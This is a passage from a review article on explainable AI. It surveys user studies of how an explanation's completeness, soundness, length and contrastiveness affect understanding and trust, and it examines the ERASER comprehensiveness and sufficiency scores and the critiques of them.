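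### Effort and trust

Kulesza and colleagues estimated whether the explanations seemed worth the trouble by subtracting participants' ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from their ratings of the benefits. The complete but unsound group had the highest score, more than three times that of the medium group or the sound but incomplete group. The sound and complete group also scored higher than those two.

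However, very low soundness increased mental demand and reduced trust. A group could report high mental demand and still have the best balance, because demand was only one of the drawbacks. One participant in the low-soundness group could not understand why the explanations kept returning to loudness and ignored everything else. The three lowest trust scores all came from this group, while most people in the sound and complete group correctly rated their explanations as highly accurate and complete.

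People could tell that something was wrong with an explanation, but not whether it was inaccurate or incomplete. Their ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and the group given complete but inaccurate explanations wrongly judged them incomplete as well.

Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete, but suggest giving up soundness before completeness if users find these too much work. That may be reasonable for a playlist, where a misleading reason does little harm. It is much riskier for loan decisions, because a refused borrower could spend a year correcting something that the lender's model doesn't use.

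### What seventeen people can show

Kulesza and colleagues call their study qualitative, and it is most convincing about the mistakes people make. In the recordings, participants neglect the flowchart, invent features and treat one feature as the whole reason for a choice. A larger experiment that recorded only test scores would have missed these mistakes.

The study is much weaker as a comparison of treatments. If the explanations had made no difference, some group would still have had at least three of the top four scores about 12 percent of the time. No treatment was low on both properties, and the medium treatment changed both at once, so the study can't measure how much each contributed.

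The scoring could also penalize participants in the medium group for believing their explanation. They saw a single decision tree, but the researchers counted "a single path through a decision tree" as an incorrect description of the system. This is a real drawback of unsound explanations, but it makes the group's low scores poor evidence against a moderate amount of detail.

### Experiments on the size of an explanation

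Two later projects used far more people and varied the size of what they had to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, with 1,250 people, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature formula was:

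price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these terms and added six more. Both formulas gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers came from the presentation.

People who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the long one were worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. But people who saw the short formula did not follow the model more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although most would have made better estimates by following it more closely.

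Seeing a formula also made people worse at catching a serious error. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the short formula gives $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment.

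Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured in more detail how much harder larger explanations are to use. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would matter. Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions.

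Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added roughly 10 seconds to each answer, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Increasing the number of new concepts from one to five added about 20 seconds. Repeating the same condition in more rules added a few seconds at most. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This complicates Buijsman's preference for abstract variables, because an abstraction can shorten an explanation but still slow down a reader who has to learn it while answering.

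None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead of causing mistakes.

### Why more detail helped in one setting and hurt in another

Much of the apparent conflict comes from conflating size with completeness. The two-feature and eight-feature formulas were both complete, as were the short and long sets of alien rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, like Lage and colleagues, mostly compared fully explained systems of different sizes. Kulesza and colleagues used the same kind of recommender throughout and varied how much of it they described.

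One comparison does conflict with the music study. In the apartment study, participants given the full eight-feature formula predicted the model less well than those given no formula. This is probably because the tasks differed. The apartment study required a quick numerical estimate, and few people can add up eight weighted terms in their heads. In the music study, people had up to two hours, could return to any sheet, and earned credit for each true thing they said about the system, so an extra sheet gave them more to say. An extra line of alien rules mostly added to what people had to search through.

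A short explanation is therefore likely to be better for someone with one narrow question, and a fuller one for someone trying to learn how a system works. Trust may follow a different pattern. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which moderate detail raised trust among people whose expectations the system had violated. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results for both understanding and trust across user studies of explanations.

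### Length in explanations by language models

Language models can write explanations of any length, so the effect of length is easy to test directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

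Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, a person would rate the right one higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with only the statement of certainty. Guessing would give 50 percent. The extra text gave reasons for the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it, so the experiment tested length more than completeness.

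Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different levels of detail more directly. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. One group saw the full reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers. Another saw a summary of the trace, and a third saw only the answer. Each group had 25 people.

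| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are somewhat more favorable to the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. However, its advantage over the summary could be due to chance because the groups were so small. People in all three groups still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

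Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, added information piece by piece, but used language models in place of human readers. The language models judged how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Given only the forecast and its input data, they were right 36 percent of the time and rated their confidence at 3.33 out of 5. When they were also given feature attributions, the forecasting model's past error rates and a written explanation, they were right 39 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance, and their confidence rose to 3.92. It is uncertain whether people would respond the same way.

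Extra detail also can't help people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail. Layout can reduce the effort of reading. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, people reported less mental load with structured explanations than with unstructured ones, with no detectable loss of understanding.

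The kind of detail matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores with counterfactuals that gave either a single value or a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. A range makes a counterfactual only slightly longer but covers many more cases.

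## The ERASER scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency

User studies are slow and their results depend heavily on the task, so researchers who build explanation methods often use automatic tests instead. Examples are the deletion and preservation checks, which remove the features an explanation names or keep only those. Two standard scores of this kind come from *ERASER* (2019), by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, a benchmark for models that process text. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and measures for comparing methods.

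### Seven tasks with human rationales

ERASER combines seven existing datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. The tasks include rating film reviews as positive or negative, checking claims against a source text, answering yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and deciding what a report of a clinical trial found. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one dataset to 4,761 in another.

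Human rationales are often sufficient without being comprehensive, because a person who has marked one damning sentence in a film review has justified a negative rating and may stop there. For some of the test examples, DeYoung and colleagues had annotators go back and mark all the supporting evidence.

One part of the benchmark tests plausibility by measuring how closely a model's rationale matches the human one. The two deletion scores are meant to test faithfulness. They use the human markings only in one version, to decide how many words to delete.

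### The two deletion scores

Let s(x) be the model's confidence in its output for the full text x, and let R be the rationale. The scores are:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Both scores track the model's confidence in its original output, even if the model would now choose another. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model relied on the deleted words, while a low sufficiency score is good because it means removing the rest of the text made little difference.

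Suppose a model rates a review as negative with a confidence of 0.95. The review contains "terrible" and "awful". Either word alone is enough for that rating, but removing both lowers the confidence to 0.50.

| Rationale | Confidence from rationale alone | Sufficiency score | Confidence without rationale | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "terrible" and "awful" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
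| "the" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| The whole review | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The word "terrible" scores very well on sufficiency as a rationale. Only the comprehensiveness score shows that this rationale is incomplete, because "awful" keeps the model's confidence high after "terrible" is removed.

The opposite happens when a prediction depends on a combination of words. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that "not good" is negative, 0.10 confident without "not", and 0.55 confident given "not" alone. The rationale "not" has a high comprehensiveness score of 0.80 but a poor sufficiency score of 0.35, because "not" has little effect on the prediction without "good".

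Both patterns occur in real data. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. The model kept its full confidence when given only the marked attack, but deleting that attack lowered its confidence by only 0.001. In another example, a model had to decide whether "A man sits on a couch" contradicts a sentence in which the man is lying down. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Deleting either these two words or everything else removed almost all of the model's confidence.

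Many methods give every word a number instead of selecting a few words. To evaluate these methods, DeYoung and colleagues use the highest-ranked words as the rationale. They either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and average the results. The table gives the averaged scores for two datasets. Attention is a set of weights that a network uses to combine information from different words. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word's internal representation. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the text.

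| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on both scores in both datasets. On the film reviews, attention agreed with the human rationales more closely than LIME did, which supports the decision to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. On the sentence pairs, attention had a worse sufficiency score than a random order.

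### Coverage, faithfulness or both

DeYoung and colleagues present both scores as measures of faithfulness, but they define comprehensiveness by whether the rationale includes all the features the model needed, so that score mixes faithfulness with coverage. In the example, "terrible" and "the" both have comprehensiveness scores close to zero, although "terrible" is a true but partial reason and "the" is not a reason. The sufficiency score distinguishes the two words, so the pair of scores is more informative than either alone.

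In this sense, a comprehensive rationale needs to cover only the evidence in favour of the output. The refused loan applicant from earlier had 30 points for income, 10 for time in the job and −20 for missed payments. Suppose the model's support for refusal is the negative of the total points, so −20 here, and deleting a feature means setting it to zero. Without the missed payments, the support is −40, so the rationale "missed payments" has a comprehensiveness score of −20 − (−40) = 20. Without any of the three features, the support is 0, so a rationale that names all of them scores −20 − 0 = −20. This score is negative even though the rationale covers every influence on the decision, because two of those influences favoured approval.

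The scores also need a limit on the length of the explanation. In the review example, an explanation that names the whole text scores as well as one that names only the two words that mattered.

### Deleted words and unfamiliar inputs

Critics of deletion tests point out that if altered inputs are unlike the training data, confidence might fall because the text is strange, not because it has lost information. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this objection is too weak as it stands, because for one fixed model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence.

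Their own objection starts from the expectation that an explanation will reflect what the model learned from its data. A model has learned nothing about kinds of input it has never seen, so its response to them depends on accidents such as its random starting settings. Suppose a model has learned to rate single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol. The symbol never appeared in training, yet every importance score depends on how the model happens to respond to it.

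Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts. For every training example, they added a copy with a random 50 to 95 percent of its words hidden. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. In a separate test on one of those datasets, it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts.

Training models on incomplete texts also changed the deletion scores. Random search tries many random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. On the yes-or-no questions, its comprehensiveness score was 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues consider the lower score more trustworthy, because odd inputs can easily make ordinary models extremely confident.

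The remedy suits developers who plan for explanations from the start, but it is less useful for explaining a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. For that case, Hase and colleagues recommend replacing words with a blank symbol or blocking the network's attention to them, because both disturbed models less than ERASER's method of deleting the words.

### Dependence on the number of words and on the model

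A less drastic form of deletion hides words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so it may look better on the sufficiency test without ranking the words any better.

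Their correction raises every attribution score to the same power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. If a method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, it keeps 1.4 of them on average. Taking square roots changes the scores to 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so the method keeps two words on average and the words stay in the same order. With this correction, Huang and Chan's new method did well on the comprehensiveness test for the language models Llama and Mistral, but no method was consistently best on the sufficiency test.

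The scores also depend on the model in ways that have nothing to do with the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two formulas for which the right explanation is known:

- Model 1 = 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d
- Model 2 = 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d

When all four features equal 1, both models output 1, and the weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of each model. Deleting Model 1's features one by one, largest weight first, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For Model 2, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Model 2 has the higher comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer features.

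Redundancy has a similar effect. When either of two features is enough for a model, as with "terrible" and "awful", deleting the first has no effect. The highest possible score for one such model was 0.6, compared with 0.925 for a model with the same weights that needed both features of each pair.

The differences were as large in real networks. On short reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models. They recommend rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Rescaling often changed which model appeared more faithfully explained, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. The objection is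 therefore serious for claims that one model is easier to explain than another, but much less serious for claims that LIME beats attention on the same model.

Carton and colleagues rescale the scores more simply, using the model's response to an empty text. One of their models labelled an empty comment as free of personal attacks, so an empty rationale for that label looked almost perfectly sufficient. In the same way, an empty explanation of the loan refusal passed the preservation check.

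### Tuning to the score

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the scores without improving the explanations. They trained a detector to classify each text as complete, a rationale on its own, or missing its rationale. Complete texts went to the original model. The system assigned full confidence to the original output when given only the rationale, and zero confidence when the rationale was missing.

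Predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness scores rose sharply.

| Explanation method | Original comprehensiveness | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector in place, randomly chosen words scored higher than LIME's choices did without it. This shows that the scores depend on how a model treats texts with words removed. Users never submit such texts, and a developer can control how the model treats them separately from how it treats ordinary texts. The result is not evidence that published scores are dishonest, because it required deliberate tampering with the model.

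Tuning for a score can also be open and well-intentioned. Hase and colleagues designed a search for the rationale with the best score, which starts from random sets of words and improves them step by step. On the yes-or-no questions it reached a comprehensiveness score of 0.73 for ordinary models, against 0.52 for LIME. Even plain random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. These are better explanations if a deletion score defines a good explanation, but if the score is only an indicator, a method that optimises it may be exploiting its faults. For this reason, Hase and colleagues are comfortable with such searches only for models trained on incomplete texts.

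### Three tests with three different winners

The tests could disagree even if deletion worked perfectly and nobody tuned anything. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how accurately an attribution predicts the change in a model's score when the input changes. The predicted change is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by how much that feature changed. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

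Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations that they put in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, A, B, C and D, each either present or absent. The input has all four, and the model gives these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
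| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |

Three attributions compete to explain the score of 20. For the two deletion scores, the rationale is each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
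| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time. Removing A lowers the score by 20 − 8 = 12 points, and removing B, C or D lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 matches all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution 2, 4, 3, 1 is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 25.5.

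For sufficiency, the researcher keeps only the rationale. A and B alone score 1, a loss of 19. B and C alone score 7, a loss of 13, the smallest of the three. For comprehensiveness, the researcher removes the rationale. Removing C and D leaves only A and B, and the score falls by 19, the largest fall of the three. A different explanation scores best on each measure, so any two measures put at least two explanations in opposite orders.

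The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score and dividing its scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities. Feature A matters most when the other three are present, but A and B add almost nothing to the score by themselves. The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how often. They also occur outside invented models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites research on a test that counts how many words must be removed before a model changes its decision. In that research, the explanations that did best on the test could have the worst sufficiency scores.

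### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices in the design of every such test. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model, the assessment is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation is the way of combining the assessments into one number. The researchers describe eight published measures in these terms, including the four below.

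| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall in the score | Average, here of one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall in the score | Average, here of one comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered inputs | A small gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Pairs the fall in the score with the group's total attribution | Correlation |

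They argue that the measures test different claims, rather than measuring the same quantity with different accuracy. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy requires a definite claim, which a rationale alone does not provide. If "terrible" is given as the reason for a negative rating, this could mean that the word is enough for the rating or that the rating depends on it. In the review example, the word is enough but the rating does not depend on it, and each score correctly judges one of these claims.

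On this view, a researcher should choose the measure that tests what matters for the explanation's purpose, and should justify the choice. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the notices that American lenders send to applicants they reject, and find that the setting justifies some choices but leaves others open.

This account explains convincingly why comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ, but it does less to answer the earlier objections. The worry about unfamiliar inputs depends on what replaces a deleted feature, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that this choice may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. Their framework also leaves out tests that retrain the model.

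### How researchers use the scores now

The scores are also used well beyond text classification. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, applied them to tables of patient data about diabetes and heart disease. Their method generates altered patient records and ranks a feature as important if its values differ strongly between the records that receive a different prediction and those that do not. It did better than competing methods on both scores, and they conclude that it is more faithful. The objection about comparing different models does not apply, because all the methods explained the same models. The result still depends on which value replaces a deleted measurement, such as a patient's blood pressure.

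Many recent papers keep the names but change the scores. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tests Cedar, a system that cites tens of features for each patient. Deleting all of them would leave little of the record, so the study computes comprehensiveness by hiding one cited feature at a time, and plots a separate curve for hiding several together. Deleting features one at a time understates the importance of redundant ones. In the review example, deleting only "terrible" or only "awful" would barely change the prediction, because the other word would still support it. The study also reverses the sufficiency score so that higher is better.

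In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) records whether the prediction flips instead of how far the confidence falls. Sun compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, and gives each type the same number of words so that none scores higher just by including more of the text. Recording only flips is a cruder measure, because a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.51 would not change a two-way prediction and so would not be counted.

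*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) looks for the input sentences behind a language model's output. Its desired results are high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the reverse of ERASER's. A reader who compared its scores with ERASER's without checking the definitions would draw the opposite conclusion. The language model may also produce the same statement after the relevant sentence is removed, because it learned the fact in training. This problem hardly arises with film reviews.

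Other work combines different tests or extends them to new kinds of explanation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both infidelity and a deletion test to six language models, which is sensible because the two can favour different explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency, completeness and necessity to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It measures sufficiency by giving the reasoning to a second model and checking how uncertain that model remains about the answer. It validates the measures by comparing two models expected to differ in faithfulness. All the measures distinguished the two models, but one measure of necessity ranked them in the reverse of the expected order.

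## Contrastive and complete explanations compared in user studies

The ERASER scores measure how well a rationale accounts for one output. A person who asks for an explanation often has a second output in mind, the one they expected. Philosophers call the actual output (P) the fact and the expected output (Q) the foil, and the question becomes "why P rather than Q?" Many researchers expect an answer to this question to be shorter and easier to follow than a complete explanation of P, but user studies only partly support this.

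### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that changing the foil can change the explanation. Suppose a drought and a lack of stored food both contributed to a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It can't explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but the lack of stored food might.

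Lipton's condition requires the explanation to cite a cause of the fact, and this cause must have no counterpart in the case of the foil. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser condition, under which the cited cause need only be one that would not have caused the foil. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than Oxford, and explained this by the invitation from Monash. If Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, because it could not have caused a visit to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

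The refused applicant in the lending example had an income of 30,000, two years in the job and two missed payments, and scored 20 when approval required 40. Suppose the lender approved a second applicant with the same income, four years in the job and one missed payment, who scored 30 + 20 − 10 = 40. Income can't explain why the lender refused the first applicant rather than the second, because it was the same for both. The explanation has to cite the first applicant's two fewer years in the job and one extra missed payment. Each difference is worth ten points, so the first applicant would have had to make up both to reach 40. Lipton leaves open how an explanation should treat several differences at once.

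The condition is also harder to apply when there is no second case. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is comparing the actual decision with one that never happened. Lipton thinks people often want this kind of comparison even when they ask about somebody else. The ideal experiment for finding out why Smith rather than Jones fell ill would compare Smith with a healthy Smith, and Jones is only a substitute. A lender can make the ideal comparison for its own model, using interventions of the kind Woodward describes.

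### Miller's argument for contrast

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought this philosophy and findings from psychology into AI research. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that people ask for explanations mainly when something surprises them. The outcome they expected is the foil, and naming it also shows which part of the model they don't understand.

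Miller also argues that complete explanations burden people too much, and that contrasts are easier to produce. In one example, a program sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. Explaining why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" requires mentioning only that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A complete explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

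Miller argues that people would find contrasts more intuitive even if a complete explanation were short enough to read, because their minds work that way. A complete explanation of an AI model may be that short, since models are arguably much simpler than the world. Miller's prediction can be tested, and it is stronger than the claim that short explanations are easier than long ones.

People often leave the foil unspoken, which is a practical difficulty because the quality of an answer can depend on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Some philosophers also doubt that there is always a foil. Miller cites Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think that people sometimes ask a plain "why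 P?" out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, calls those who think all explanation is contrastive "contrastivists".

### How a contrast differs from a counterfactual

An explanation can refer to a foil, which is a different outcome, without using a counterfactual, which starts from a different input. For example, a doctor who had one drug in mind may ask why a system recommends another, and the answer could be that the recommended drug is less likely to interact with the patient's other medicines. This answer compares two outputs without imagining any change to the patient.

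Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are nearly the same when there are only two outcomes. If a lender can only refuse or approve a loan, any change that removes the refusal brings approval. The counterfactual "With an income of 50,000, the loan would be approved" therefore also answers the contrastive question "why refuse rather than approve?" Naming the foil adds nothing to that question, because approval is the only alternative.

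Now suppose the lender refuses applicants who score below 30, sends those who score from 30 to 39 to a loan officer, and approves the rest. With an income of 40,000, the refused applicant would score 40 + 10 − 20 = 30 and go to the loan officer. This counterfactual explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than referring them, but not why it didn't approve the loan. The choice of foil matters even more for a language model, which chooses each word from many thousands.

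### A logical definition and its cost

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines answers to "why P but not Q?" in formal logic. An answer has three parts: what makes this case a P, what would make it a Q instead, and the context that both share. Each of the first two parts, together with the shared context, must guarantee its outcome. The answer must be as short as possible, and among equally short answers, the one with more shared context is better.

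Their example is a bird with a pouch under its beak, a white body and webbed feet. It is large and has no grey wing. One classifier labels any bird with a beak pouch a pelican. Another labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. There are two reasonable answers to why this bird is a pelican and not a seagull:

- The smallest change: "It has a pouch and is large. If it had no pouch and were small, it would be a seagull."
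- The shortest reasons: "It has a pouch. If it had no pouch, were small and had a grey wing, it would be a seagull."

The second answer changes three features of the bird instead of two, but it doesn't need to include the white body or the webbed feet. Geibinger and colleagues therefore define a separate problem for each kind of answer. They also prove a result that generalizes the loan example: if the description of the case is complete and Q means "not P", the smallest-change answer is a counterfactual that alters as few features as possible.

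Most of these problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems that ask whether some x passes a test for every y. Here x is a candidate explanation and y is a possible input. A program has to search through the candidates and, before accepting one, check that no input fits the stated reasons but gets a different output. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible inputs, and no known method is fast for every model. For the two bird questions, the proof covers versions in which both the case and the answer are plain lists of facts.

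This is a worst-case result, and small models can be manageable. Geibinger and colleagues computed answers for decision trees three or four levels deep. One tree classified an iris as the species versicolor rather than virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. The shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm.

The result still complicates the claim that contrasts are easier to produce. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for P alone, without a foil, is in the same complexity class, so by this measure adding a foil does not make the task easier. Printing a whole decision tree requires no search, so a contrast may be much slower to compute than the tree, though quicker to read.

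### Predicting moves in a maze

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared contrastive and complete explanations directly in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward to produce a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The study used randomly generated policies for a player called Bob in a 20-by-20 maze.

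A complete explanation was a decision tree in which every branch ended in one of Bob's five actions (up, down, left, right or stay put). In a contrastive explanation, some branches ended in "same as Alice" instead. Participants had already memorised Alice's policy. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something blocks her way.

Of the 87 people who took part online, 51 passed the practice questions. Each predicted Bob's action eight times, four with each kind of explanation. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and used response time as their main measure.

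| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |

Participants were faster, found the task easier, or both, with complete explanations whenever these were as short as the contrastive ones or shorter. Contrastive explanations never did significantly better, even when they were about half as long. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but each percentage was based on only about 50 answers, so a real difference of ten points could easily have failed to reach significance.

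These results count against Miller's stronger prediction, that people find contrasts more intuitive regardless of length, but they are weaker evidence against contrast in general. Narayanan and colleagues kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen, and they expect contrastive explanations to do better when complete ones are much larger and therefore harder to use.

### Learning to choose an exercise

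A person may use a decision aid for a year without getting better at making the decision alone. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025) argues that this happens partly because explanations usually justify the system's choice without addressing what the user would have chosen. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built explanations that contrast the system's choice with the one an ordinary person would probably have made.

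The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictitious person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The system recommended pilates. A second model, trained on the choices of people without expertise, predicted that many would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits and its setting. GPT-4 wrote both kinds of explanation, but the two models supplied the choices and the points of difference.

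Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 628 people in five groups. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The system's advice was right in about 71 percent of cases. One group saw a contrast with the choice its members were predicted to make, and another saw a contrast with a randomly selected exercise. People in a third group chose first, then saw a contrast with their own choice. The table gives scores adjusted for how well people did at the start.

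| Help in the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Not applicable |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

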